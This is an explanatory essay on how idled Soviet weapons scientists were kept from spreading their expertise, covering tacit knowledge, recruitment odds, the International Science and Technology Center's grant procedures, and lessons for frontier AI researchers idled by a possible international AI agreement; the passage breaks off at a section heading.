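# Keeping Idled Weapons Scientists from Spreading Their Skills, and the Lessons for Frontier AI Researchers

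## What happens to expertise when a weapons programme stops

When a government shrinks or closes a weapons programme, it can dismantle the equipment and lock up the materials, but the scientists and engineers keep what they know. Another state may recruit them or force them to use that knowledge. *Weapons brain drain* is the spread of weapons expertise through people, whether they emigrate, advise from home or train foreigners. The usual remedy is *redirection*, which means paying or helping weapons scientists to do civilian work.

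The victors of the Second World War faced the problem in Germany in 1945. It returned on a much larger scale when the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991. It may also arise in artificial intelligence (AI), where several groups have proposed international limits on development that would take many of the field's most skilled people off their usual work.

### The Soviet complex around 1992

Nobody knew exactly how many former Soviet citizens had weapons expertise. Robert Gates, then the US Director of Central Intelligence, told a Senate committee in January 1992 that nearly one million had worked on producing nuclear weapons, and that one or two thousand of them had the skill to design one. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation Can Reduce Nuclear Risks of Soviet Breakup*, which cites his testimony, also estimates that three to five thousand people had experience producing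 plutonium or enriching uranium, the two ways to make a bomb's explosive material. The National Research Council's *Emigration of Scientists and Engineers* (1996) covers only Russia but includes chemical and biological weapons. It gives a core of 10,000 to 20,000 scientists, engineers and technicians, and another 40,000 to 50,000 people whose knowledge might interest a hostile state. Those figures came from the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which had some reason to estimate high because it funded civilian projects for these same people.

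The cost of supporting idled weapons scientists depends on whether the programme covers two thousand people or a million. A scientist in the former Soviet Union could live on $300 to $400 a month in May 1994, according to *Proliferation and the Former Soviet Union* (1994), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress. At $400 a month, a year's support would have cost under $10 million for 2,000 designers, about $340 million for 70,000 specialists, and nearly $5 billion for all one million people.

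Much of the nuclear work took place in ten closed cities, which outsiders could not freely enter. Even in 1999, after years of cuts, the cities' nuclear facilities employed about 130,000 people, some 75,000 of them in the defence programme, according to *Stewards and Custodians* (Bukharin, 1999). Two of the cities, Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, housed the laboratories that designed warheads, the rough equivalents of Los Alamos and Livermore in the United States. The cities' residents had lived well by Soviet standards.

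Then the state ran short of money. In the late spring of 1993, both design laboratories went two months without paying their staff, and pay resumed only after protest rallies. That June, a Doctor of Sciences, a rank above the Western PhD, earned less than a railroad conductor. Managers told scientists to grow vegetables. Russia's institutes had employed close to a million scientists and engineers of all kinds in 1991, but only 650,000 to 750,000 by 1994. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development estimated that a country of Russia's income could sustain 350,000 to 400,000 researchers and technicians, so no one could expect the old jobs to come back once the crisis passed. The weapons institutes shrank less than the civilian ones, though Arzamas-16 still went from about 25,000 staff to 20,000.

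Senator Sam Nunn warned that the world was on the verge of either the greatest destruction of nuclear weapons in history or the greatest spread of weapons, materials and know-how. In November 1991, Congress authorised $400 million to help secure and destroy Soviet weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*. Reports then emerged that Middle Eastern agents were recruiting in Moscow.

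Some of the warnings may have been exaggerated. Vladimir Belugin, the scientific director at Arzamas-16, said in June 1993 that Iraq had offered his laboratory $2 billion for a warhead. He gave no independent confirmation, and that March he had said that the laboratory had lost no workers to foreign offers. Laboratory directors wanted aid, and frightening donors was one way to get it. The Office of Technology Assessment made this point too, and in 1994 it knew of no confirmed case of a Russian nuclear specialist going to work for a state such as Iraq or Libya. It still thought the threat too serious to dismiss, because recruiters could approach so many specialists and the specialists had become so poor.

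### How expertise travels

Most people picture weapons expertise spreading through emigration. In December 1992 Russian police stopped more than 50 rocket specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to well-paid jobs in North Korea. They all held valid visas and the police acted at the last moment, so the affair may have been a sting. The general statistics suggest a much smaller problem. Slightly more than 2,000 people working in science and related services left Russia each year between 1990 and 1993, and of 35,000 emigrants from all sectors in the second half of 1992, only 67 held a candidate degree, roughly a PhD, and seven a doctorate. These totals offer limited reassurance, because a few of the right people could matter more to a weapons programme than a thousand others, and Russia's own statisticians called the data on departing scientists very limited.

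Short visits abroad are harder to monitor. Of the 1,200 scientists at the Ioffe physics institute, about 100 were working abroad at any given time. Nearly all of this work was presumably ordinary science, so a border guard could not have identified any exceptions.

A specialist can also advise a foreign programme without leaving home, and a count of emigrants would miss such people. The Office of Technology Assessment collected press reports that Russian missile experts, and possibly nuclear experts, worked for China both on site and by e-mail. They reportedly earned around $24,000 a year plus benefits, at least five times what they could earn otherwise. Chinese media reportedly spoke of up to 3,000 recruits, a figure nobody seems to have checked.

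Teaching spreads skill more slowly. A professor who never discusses a weapon can still train foreign students in the physics, chemistry or engineering that a weapon requires, and the students take that knowledge home.

Finally, a state may use force or blackmail. Soviet forces took German specialists east after 1945 whether or not they wished to go. Poverty makes scientists easier to pressure, since people in debt are more open to bribes and can be threatened once they have taken one. A research grant may guard against bribery, but it does not protect scientists from being taken by force.

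Most of those who left Russian laboratories took none of these routes. Institute directors told the National Research Council that many of their best people had gone into commerce inside Russia, a loss they thought worse for Russian science than emigration. *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) reports that tens of thousands had by then left their laboratories to seek their fortunes, while few weapons specialists had sold secrets. Falling staff numbers at an institute are therefore poor evidence that its knowledge is reaching a foreign weapons programme.

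### Skills abroad and teams at home

The danger discussed so far is that another actor gains the skills. A separate danger, which people often confuse with the first, is that the scientists' own state may keep a team ready to resume the programme. A designer who turns down every foreign offer and keeps working in the same office poses no risk of passing the skills to another actor, but may be the reason the programme could restart quickly.

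Russia planned to cut tens of thousands of defence workers while keeping the people it could not replace. In 1998 the government decided to reduce the defence workforce of the closed cities to 40,000 by 2005. Meanwhile the Ministry of Atomic Energy had listed over 100 key positions and areas of expertise that it had to maintain, including those of its "critical knowledge carriers", and found that more than 90 percent of the posts were filled.

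Retaining expertise was still difficult. Bukharin describes small teams, built up over many years, in which newcomers learned on the job from veterans. Younger specialists were leaving, older ones were staying past retirement because pensions were so small, and almost nobody was joining. He projected that Chelyabinsk-70 would have less than half its staff left by 2005 if it hired no one. If a state neglects a team, the team will break up on its own, but over a decade or so rather than a year.

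Whether this loss of expertise is welcome depends on which danger one is worried about. Bukharin thought it was bad, because Russia would still have warheads and need competent people to keep them safe and dismantle the old ones. But in the United States, critics of the programme that preserved American design skills argued that keeping the ability to design new warheads was itself a danger to arms control.

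The two dangers can call for opposite policies. Paying a designer to stay at Arzamas-16 keeps that person out of Iraq, but it also keeps the Russian team together. The Office of Technology Assessment counted this as an advantage, since redirection would let Russia "retain its valuable stock of human capital". Breaking up the team would weaken the home state's ability to resume the programme, but would leave its members free to sell their skills elsewhere. Washington could accept an intact Russian team because Russia was going to remain a nuclear power anyway. When an agreement is meant to stop its own parties from building something, a team that one party keeps together is a large part of what the others have to worry about.

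### Latent capability and breakout time

An actor has *latent capability* if it has the means to build something forbidden but is not building it now. *Breakout time* is how long that actor would need to get the forbidden capability after deciding to break the restriction. Both ideas are common in nuclear policy. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, asks how quickly a government could develop a weapon from its present level of expertise and technology if it chose to.

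Scholars have estimated which states could build nuclear weapons partly by whether they have the necessary specialists. Stephen Meyer's 1984 study set out technical and economic conditions for a weapons programme, including having metallurgists, chemical engineers, nuclear engineers and specialists in explosives and electronics. Meyer could not observe these specialists directly, so he assumed a state had nuclear engineers if it had run a research reactor for three years, and experts in explosives and electronics if it made or assembled cars and also made radios and televisions. He found 34 capable states in 1982. Richard Stoll updated the study and counted 48 in 1992, after assuming that any state could buy uranium.

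Sagan objects that these measures leave out whether a state can get highly enriched uranium or plutonium, without which it cannot make a nuclear weapon. This omission can produce absurd ratings. A later index of the same kind rated Trinidad and Tobago closer to a bomb in 2001 than North Korea, which tested one in 2006. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) uses a stricter test, whether a state has a working plant for enriching uranium or separating plutonium, and counts 32 states that have passed it at some point.

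Skilled people can still shorten breakout time, but how much depends on which job they speed up. Breaking out involves several jobs, such as producing the material and designing the device, and when these run side by side, the slowest one sets the breakout time. Suppose a state needs five years to build an enrichment plant and two to design a weapon. Hiring a foreign warhead designer would save it no time, but hiring an engineer who has already made an enrichment plant work might save it years. At a Wilson Center discussion of latency, one participant made the general point that outside assistance could be decisive for a state's latent capacity. A team that stayed together at home also helps its own government, which can skip the years of recruiting and training.

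### The same problem under an AI agreement

An agreement to limit AI could leave a similar group of experts idle. The draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would track specialised chips, cap the size of training runs (the computations that produce a model) and restrict some research. It would restrict research because better algorithms would soon weaken limits on chips alone. By the estimate the paper uses, algorithmic improvements cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to about a third of what it was a year earlier.

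*Restricted research* here means AI research that an agreement would ban or monitor. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects that under such an agreement, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could keep serving their existing models but could no longer work to make frontier models more capable. That would idle many *frontier AI researchers*, the people whose skills help to build the most capable general-purpose models. As with Gates's million, the number of these researchers depends mostly on who is counted. Scher puts it at tens of thousands, within a range from thousands (technical staff at the leading companies) to tens of millions (every software engineer and every employee of an AI chip company).

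Idled AI researchers would probably not be short of money, because their employers would still have customers and income. But there would still be two dangers. One is that a government outside the agreement, or a secret project inside it, might hire them. The other is that their own companies or governments might keep the teams intact for when the limits end. Planning for that is sensible, since most proposals foresee an end, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) observes.

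Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts breakout into a simple model of two countries, a leader and a follower. The follower's rate of progress has two parts:

*progress per month = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)*

The second part is diffusion, the passing of knowledge from leader to follower. In Gan's example δ is about 0.106, so diffusion closes roughly a tenth of the gap each month, and at the start it supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress. Diffusion fades as the gap narrows, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. If both countries pause while their stocks of chips keep growing, a follower that secretly restarts after two years needs only 5.74 months to catch up, which leaves the other side less time to notice and respond.

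The two human dangers fit the model's two terms fairly well. A retained team adds to the follower's own research, and a hired foreigner adds to diffusion. The model cannot show how much they add, because it uses a single δ for every route by which knowledge travels, including published papers. Its numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates for any real country.

The nuclear comparison is imperfect in two ways. First, chips are roughly the equivalent of plutonium, but a researcher can do a good deal with very few of them. Scher cites an analysis finding that around half of the algorithmic innovations used in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work using less computing power than eight high-end chips provide. Showing that an idea works at full scale takes far more. Second, AI systems already do part of the research, and Scher expects them to do a substantial share,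 perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Copies of a model might then matter more than the people who built it.

No such agreement is in force as of early December 2026. At a Washington summit in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, with talks on AI to follow in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). In Shenzhen in November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The heads of the largest AI companies also signed a "morally binding" pledge at the White House, but it gives no public authority the power to impose sanctions (Görgen, 2026, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*). OpenAI's chief scientist,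 Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers adopt common capability limits. On 2 December, Fauchet (2026) was still calling for a global agreement, in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*.

No AI researcher has yet lost work to a treaty, so any forecast of what they would do has to rely on evidence from elsewhere. Economic theory can suggest when a scientist's knowledge is worth buying, but not how often anyone buys it. Programme records show who took the grants. Case histories show how some experts ended up abroad, but they are biased towards the cases that came to light. Surveys and natural experiments come closest to testing whether money changes behaviour, and audits check whether the money reached the right people. The AI labour market can be observed directly, but only without a ban in place.

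## Theory: what a scientist's knowledge is worth to a new employer

### The poor scientist and the rich buyer

The simplest theory of weapons brain drain treats it as a labour market. Some scientists have lost most of their income, some governments have money and no weapon, and the wider the gap in pay, the more people should cross it. Russia's pay crisis gave its scientists both more reason and more opportunity to sell what they knew, according to PONARS Eurasia's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*

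*Bioweapons from Russia*, a 1999 article by Jonathan Tucker in Issues in Science and Technology, says that senior biologists from the Soviet germ-weapons programme earned about $100 a month in the late 1990s, when they were paid at all, while Iran reportedly offered some former bioweapons scientists as much as $5,000. Russian scientists told reporters that most of those who got such offers had refused, though at least five colleagues had gone to Iran. If pay alone had decided the matter, nearly all would have accepted. Even if a hundred times as many had gone to Iran, they would have been under 1 percent of the roughly 70,000 people the programme once employed.

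Tucker's explanation was that few Russians wanted to leave family and friends for an alien culture, even for more money. Parachini, Mosher and colleagues (2005), in a briefing for the research organisation RAND, argued more generally that a simple supply-and-demand model leaves out the barriers and disincentives that had kept the number of actual cases low.

Some barriers are on the buyer's side, because a foreign government may not know what a stranger's skills are worth, or may suspect a trap. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the bioweapons institute at Obolensk, wrote in his memoir that in March 1992, desperate for work, he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. He reportedly got no reply.

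A hire therefore depends on two decisions, the scientist's and the employer's. The scientist weighs the extra pay against exile, the risk of arrest and perhaps guilt. A grant at home narrows the pay gap and leaves those deterrents in place, so a modest grant may be enough to keep someone who could earn far more abroad. The employer has to judge how much faster the work would go with this person than with only documents, machines and its own staff.

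### What the documents leave out

A government that steals or buys a weapons programme's documents may still have reason to hire scientists, because documents do not fully convey *tacit knowledge*, the skill people learn by doing and from colleagues. Riding a bicycle is the standard example, since most people who can do it could not write down how.

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi used this idea to challenge the belief that nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons. They argued that files can preserve explicit knowledge, but tacit knowledge dies out if its holders stop practising and train no successors. After a long enough break in designing and making weapons, perhaps two generations, even a state with complete archives would have to reinvent part of the bomb. A version of their argument also appears in MacKenzie's book *Knowing Machines* (1996).

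Their first evidence comes from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, where even the physicists in charge expected the job to be small. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be the laboratory's director, thought about six theorists could solve the theoretical design problems. The first staffing plan that autumn provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered around 3,000. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site, but most of the surprises were practical problems. Explosives cracked or formed bubbles in the mould, for example, and the detonators had to fire almost simultaneously.

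MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s designers relied on computer programs of up to a million lines, but they said these had not made their craft explicit. By their account the programs left out major pieces of physics, and a prediction within 25 percent of the measured explosive yield counted as pretty good. Knowing when to distrust the program took judgement, which juniors picked up by working beside seniors and seeing their designs tested. A new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee tried to put it all into a classified textbook and gave up. The country had about fifty good designers at the time, by one estimate, and had never had more than eighty.

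Many of these witnesses opposed a ban on nuclear tests, so they had an interest in saying that their craft depended on testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a ban also accepted the role of judgement, as did the laboratories' computer specialists. A harder problem is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on compact, highly tuned warheads. A state building its first bomb could settle for a cruder design, which tolerates more error.

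### What later nuclear states had to repeat

Later nuclear programmes are better evidence on how countries build a first bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos, gave it a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. No veteran of the American project joined the Soviet team, though German specialists worked on other parts of the Soviet programme. Copying the bomb took four years, slightly longer than the original project. The team's leader, Yuli Khariton, recalled that his scientists had to repeat all the Americans' calculations and experiments. He first asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. In 1948 the project had to bring in an experienced mechanical engineer because the scientists knew too little about production.

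Britain had people as well as information. More than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, and they helped write a manual from memory so that Britain would not have to repeat the work done there. Britain still needed five years to build a bomb. Its veterans could list the bomb's components, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. Weeks before the test, the team was filling gaps between the explosive blocks with adhesive tape.

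Britain had the veterans but took longer than the Soviet Union, which had the documents. This is evidence against the view that hiring experts is decisive, but it does not show that the veterans were useless. Stalin gave his project enormous priority, while other British agencies resisted releasing skilled staff and Britain had less to spend on making plutonium. Every programme was also producing its own bomb material while it worked on design, so we cannot tell from the dates how long design alone would have taken. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this, and claim only that each state had to redo much of the work.

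Iraq comes closest to showing how a lack of experts can hold back a weapons programme. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its nuclear programme had money, computers, a thorough collection of published research and much specialised Western equipment, including furnaces for casting uranium and cameras for studying implosions. After some fifteen years it still had no bomb. Some of the delay came from an Israeli air raid in 1981, which had forced Iraq onto the harder route of enriching uranium. But inspectors who dismantled the programme after the war also found a shortage of skilled people, both for enrichment and for weapon design. Experienced specialists are probably worth most to a buyer that, like Iraq, has nearly everything else. That condition is hard to meet, because a nuclear programme needs so much. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists requirements ranging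 from enriched uranium to institutions able to manage a large construction project, and he calls the list incomplete.

### Bioweapons and the skills of teams

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that biological weapons are slow and costly to develop and that extra spending rarely brings the expected results, even though the materials are cheap and found in nature, which should make a recruiter's task easier. She compares the large American and Soviet programmes with smaller ones run by Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Living organisms change with handling and surroundings, so small habits of laboratory work can decide whether a process succeeds.

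Much of this skill belongs to groups. When the United States and the Soviet Union moved bioweapons work from one of their own sites to another, they met long delays and repeated failures. Aum lost know-how just by moving its operation from Tokyo to Mount Fuji. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of scholarly reviews of the book, also recounts the book's example from open science. In 2012 a team published an eight-page article on making a bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. The article drew on ten years of preparation and four years of research by a large group working in one place. An employer who hired one member of that group would get only part of the group's skill.

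Management mattered as well. In an earlier article, *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that collecting the necessary information and expertise was not enough for success. Secrecy kept colleagues from learning from each other. Iraq replaced trained scientists with party loyalists, and Soviet staff sometimes faked results to satisfy the plan. Kathleen Vogel, who has worked closely with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, similarly argues in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) that threat assessments cover materials and techniques but neglect the social conditions in which people make them work.

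This lowers what a foreign scientist should be worth, particularly to the governments people worry about most. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist and one of the roundtable's reviewers, argues that the states that most want such weapons are the least likely to get them, because they treat their scientists so badly. A scientist recruited from a functioning laboratory would join an organisation that wastes the talent it already has.

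Hymans also identifies the theory's weak point, which is that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley never defines success, so it is unclear what the barriers prevent. The Soviet programme was still struggling to make a proper battlefield weapon in the 1980s, yet in 1979 one of its plants leaked anthrax that might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown towards the city. Killing civilians at random takes less skill than hitting an army at a chosen time. Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, wonders how such a badly run programme produced anything useful. Judging by these five programmes, lone recruits may well achieve little, but the cases were chosen for their detail and cannot be used to estimate a failure rate.

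### Reasons to need fewer experts

The opposing view is that published science, computers and simple designs have made experienced people less necessary. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory tested part of this view in a secret exercise, the Nth Country Experiment. It asked three young physicists, chosen because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a design, as Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts. Undergraduates at Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reportedly drafted roughly feasible designs too. But none of these people had to cast the metal or make the explosives, the stages at which the Soviet and British teams struggled. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a state does not need to hire someone to explain how a bomb works, but it provides little evidence about building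 one.

Simulation and ready-made equipment go further, because they replace some of the hands-on work. During the war, a group of women at Los Alamos did the arithmetic for implosion on hand-operated calculators. By the mid-1990s, anyone could buy a computer as fast as those the weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that this makes the job easier, but cite Iraq as proof that skilled people were still needed. That was true with the machines of 1991, but tools keep replacing skills that people once had to learn by hand, so the Iraqi case does not show what a buyer would need today.

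The same dispute continues in biology. Lynn Eden, introducing the roundtable, asked whether Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument would still hold given CRISPR, which made gene editing much faster and more precise. In a January 2024 podcast from George Mason University, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley held that new tools, including AI, do not overcome the barrier because they require new expertise. That was before AI systems could carry out long technical tasks largely unaided. New tools may still need expert users, but they could need far fewer of them, with far fewer years of training.

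Simple designs could bypass some of the craft. In the 1970s Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued that anyone who obtained plutonium could build a crude bomb with shop-bought parts, shaping plastic explosive by hand around kitchen mixing bowls. Other specialists disagreed, and Taylor later co-authored a more cautious analysis. He and his co-authors still concluded that terrorists could build a weapon, but only with people experienced in several distinct fields, from metallurgy to explosives. Nobody is known to have tried, and MacKenzie and Spinardi do not rule out that it could be done.

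They also concede that knowing a task is possible saves effort, because a programme can pick one proven route and ignore the rest, and that useful tacit knowledge exists outside weapons laboratories. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* examines where new nuclear states found their workforce if they were not hiring unemployed Soviet designers. Civil nuclear power is a likely source, since reactor engineers learn to handle and machine the metals used in bombs. Makers of armour-piercing shells also have a relevant skill, because they learn to shape explosions. South Africa's engineers gained competence from foreign help intended for nuclear power rather than for its bomb.

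All this affects which people are worth hiring more than whether a new employer needs to hire at all. Publication has reduced the value of knowing the principles, which is what famous physicists are known for. It has done less to reduce the value of a person who can tell by eye when a metal surface is clean enough to bond. The American laboratories found no instrument that did this as well. Parachini and colleagues likewise warn that the risk extends past scientists to skilled technicians, retirees, and key administrative and support staff who can provide sensitive information. Most employees in the Soviet bioweapons programme had no doctorate, but technicians learned about dangerous strains and the design of the bomblets that would spread them. A redirection programme that pays only senior scientists would leave these people out.

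### Five specialists: an illustration

The benefit of making scientists less willing to leave depends on how many others could take their place. Suppose a project needs five specialists, each with a different skill, and a grant programme cuts each scientist's chance of leaving from 25 percent to 12 percent, with everyone deciding independently. The two percentages come from a survey of Russian scientists, but the rest of the example is invented, and saying in a survey that you would leave is very different from leaving.

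If the recruiter needs five particular people and each has a 25 percent chance of being willing, the chance of getting all five is 0.25 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 1,000. If each person's chance is 12 percent, that falls to about 1 in 40,000. Roughly halving each person's chance of being willing therefore cuts the recruiter's chance of getting all five about 39-fold.

Now suppose that 200 people hold each skill and the recruiter can approach them all. The expected number willing falls from 50 to 24 per skill. The recruiter needs only one of each, so the grants have made almost no difference to whether the project gets its team. Most of the change happens with far fewer than 200 people:

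| People the recruiter can approach for each skill | Chance of filling all five posts at 25% willing | Chance at 12% willing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0025% |
| 5 | 26% | 2% |
| 10 | 75% | 20% |
| 20 | 98% | 67% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 99% |
| 200 | almost certain | almost certain |

Incentives therefore help most when few people have a skill or those people are hard to find. If 200 people have a skill but a foreign agent can safely approach only ten, the row for ten applies, because the result depends on how many people the recruiter can reach. Lower willingness also makes the search riskier for the recruiter. With plenty of people to ask, filling the five posts would take an average of 20 approaches if 25 percent are willing and about 42 if 12 percent are. The average number of people who refuse, and who might report the approach, would rise from 15 to about 37.

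Assuming that people choose independently overstates the grants' effect in the case of five named people. Colleagues share an employer, a town and a view of the future, and one departure may encourage the next. If the five would only leave as a team, the grants would cut the chance of getting them from 25 percent to 12 percent, a drop of about half rather than 39-fold. Since so much tacit knowledge belongs to teams, a recruiter might prefer to hire a whole group. It would therefore make sense to support laboratories as well as individuals, although this would also keep the home state's team together.

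### How long the knowledge lasts

A scientist who has been idle for years is worth less to a new employer, because unused skills fade. The loss can be hard to notice. When the United States suspended nuclear tests for three years from 1958, some senior staff left the laboratories and younger staff grew more confident in their calculations. A test after the moratorium showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected many of the weapons. In the early 2000s, after a wave of retirements, the US government struggled to reproduce a foam it had previously made for Trident missile warheads, and costs rose, because it had lost some of the skill.

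The loss of tacit knowledge can help disarmament. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) includes it, along with the unravelling of materials and institutions, among the changes that would make giving up nuclear weapons hard to reverse.

Skills also lose value when a field moves on. Nobody now needs a team that can compute an implosion by hand. How much value they lose depends on what the new employer wants. A designer who last worked in 1960 would be out of date at Livermore but could still be very valuable to a state that has never built a bomb. AI research skills may date much faster, since the methods change so often. A ban that really stopped work everywhere would slow this loss, because nobody would be producing newer methods. The idled experts would get out of practice, but the methods they remembered would still be the most advanced available.

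Civilian work can also slow the loss of skills. An explosives specialist who moves to mining or the manufacture of artificial diamonds may go on shaping blast waves, and a bomb physicist who moves to reactor design still works with neutrons. Such jobs are the easiest for these scientists to find and the most likely to suit them, but they also keep the old skills in practice, so the scientists may remain worth recruiting for as long as the jobs last. A job in banking would let the skills fade, but a scientist might not be willing to take it.

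## How the science centres paid weapons scientists to do civilian work

In 1991 Germany became the first Western country to propose an international fund for Soviet weapons scientists. The United States and Russia took up the idea early in 1992, the European Community replaced Germany in the talks, and Japan joined. These four parties signed the agreement creating the ISTC on 27 November 1992, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996). The ISTC's main purpose was to give people who knew how to make weapons of mass destruction, or missiles to carry them, a chance to use their skills for peaceful work. The agreement also listed wider aims, such as supporting basic research, protecting the environment and helping the former Soviet states move to market economies.

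The centre could not open without Russia's approval, and as many as five committees of the Russian parliament, the Supreme Soviet, argued over the agreement. Opponents said that diplomatic immunity would let the centre's staff spy without punishment, and that its auditors would gain access to highly sensitive sites. They also disliked giving foreign governments influence over what Russian scientists worked on. President Yeltsin dissolved the parliament in the autumn of 1993, before it ratified the agreement, and that December the four parties signed a protocol to start the centre provisionally. The protocol took effect on 2 March 1994, according to CORDIS's *Protocol on the establishment of an International Science and Technology Centre*.

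### One project, step by step

If physicists at Arzamas-16, the warhead laboratory, wanted to spend two and a half years on a civilian problem, they would write a proposal that named a manager, described the expected results and divided the cost into salaries, equipment, materials, travel and overhead. The ISTC's *Statute* (1994) let anyone submit a proposal, including a private person or a foreign government.

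The Russian government had to consent before the centre's governing board could vote on a proposal. If it had not answered within 30 days, the centre would tell the board, but silence did not count as consent. Victor Alessi, the first American board member, and Ronald Lehman, the board's chairman, write in *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (1998) that a Russian agency approved each proposal before the centre examined it, and that the proposal listed each scientist's name, speciality and experience. Both men knew the procedure well and had a stake in its reputation. The requirement for Russian approval went some way to meet the parliament's worry about foreigners meddling in Russian security. A ministry could also use it to keep its most valued designers on weapons work, by leaving them off the list.

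Scientific advisers from each party then had 30 days to judge whether the research was sound and the team qualified. The State Department organised a separate review in Washington, where scientists from the national laboratories assessed the technical quality and worked out what percentage of the team had made weapons. Several agencies checked the project against American policy. A further review looked for research that could also help a weapons programme, since a civilian grant might improve the skills it was supposed to divert. Each proposal received a technical grade, a policy decision and a priority rating. The ratings mattered because the centre never had enough money for all the good proposals.

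Each funding party chose which projects to pay for instead of paying into a common pool, which presumably made the spending easier to defend at home. But this left nobody responsible for finding the most dangerous scientists and making sure someone funded them. The Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise* similarly criticizes the State Department for working harder to keep the funders in agreement than to identify the people most likely to spread their skills.

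The United States would pay the whole cost of a project only if most of its scientists had worked on weapons of mass destruction. When it shared the cost with another party, it accepted a smaller proportion, sometimes less than half. It never required every scientist to have a weapons background, because a bomb designer moving into an unfamiliar field needed colleagues who already knew it. Of the specialists on ISTC projects in 1995, 63 percent had a background in nuclear weapons, 16 percent in missiles, 4 percent in biological weapons and 3 percent in chemical weapons, and the rest came from other fields. The biological share looks very small given the size of the Soviet germ-weapons programme, and by 1998 the centre was under pressure to spend more on biologists and chemists.

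The centre had up to 45 days to collect the reviews, and the board normally had at least another 45 to consider the proposal before voting at its next meeting. The board usually met three times a year, so a proposal that spent 90 days in these two stages and then just missed a meeting would wait about seven months in total for a decision. The centre then had to negotiate a contract with the institute. The International Science Foundation, set up in 1992, moved faster and soon made more than 25,000 emergency grants of $500 each, but these went to basic researchers, and a single payment did nothing to move anyone into civilian work.

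### Paying the scientist and checking the work

Once a project began, the centre paid salaries straight into the scientists' bank accounts, because the institutes were desperate for cash. When an institute won an industrial contract or a grant, it usually spent the money on salaries that were already months late and rarely raised anyone's pay. The statute also capped the institute's overhead at 10 percent of direct costs, excluding equipment and travel. On a project with $200,000 of salaries and materials and $100,000 of equipment and travel, the institute could take at most $20,000.

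Even when scientists were paid directly, an institute's director could reduce a grant-holder's ordinary salary and give the difference to colleagues without grants. The National Research Council noted that some of this might happen. The grant would then partly support the whole laboratory, including people not named in any proposal. That would give more people a reason to stay, but it would also help Russia keep its weapons teams together.

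The grants were free of Russian tax. Foreign governments would have struggled to justify to their taxpayers giving part of the money for peaceful research to the state that owned the weapons, and the exemption let the same money pay for more work. Russia still provided the centre's building and local staff, maintained the institutes, and paid for benefits such as health care and housing, which a tax on the salaries would have helped fund.

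The funders could inspect a project and audit its accounts with at least 20 days' notice, unless the project's contract set a different period. The contract also listed the rooms, equipment, documents and people that inspectors could see, and the institute could close off everything else. The institute had to keep its records for up to two years after the project ended and return any unspent money. If it broke the terms, the funders could demand all the money back. These rules were a compromise between donors who wanted proof that the work was real and a host that suspected them of spying. Auditors could confirm that a team had done its civilian project, but could not find out what its members did with the rest of their time.

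Inventors also stood to gain if the project succeeded commercially. The institute normally owned any patents, the funding party got an exclusive licence for its own territory, and the named inventors received at least 15 percent of the royalties the institute earned.

### What a grant was worth

In 1996 a mid-level researcher in Russia earned about $100 a month, and institutes sometimes failed to pay. By July 1998 the centre had approved projects worth nearly $175 million for 21,000 people, and the average project lasted 30 months. That comes to about $280 per person per month, which had to cover equipment, materials, travel and overhead as well as pay. If half went to pay, which is only a guess, a scientist who worked throughout a project would have received around $140 a month. Many participants probably worked part-time, so their pay for each full month of work would have been higher.

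A small grant could easily double a scientist's official income. Alessi and Lehman write of scientists who wanted to stay at home and needed enough money to do so with dignity. The centre did not try to match the pay that Iran reportedly offered some biologists. The approach was cheap only because Russian salaries had collapsed. A programme that had to double AI researchers' incomes would cost far more.

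### What the totals count

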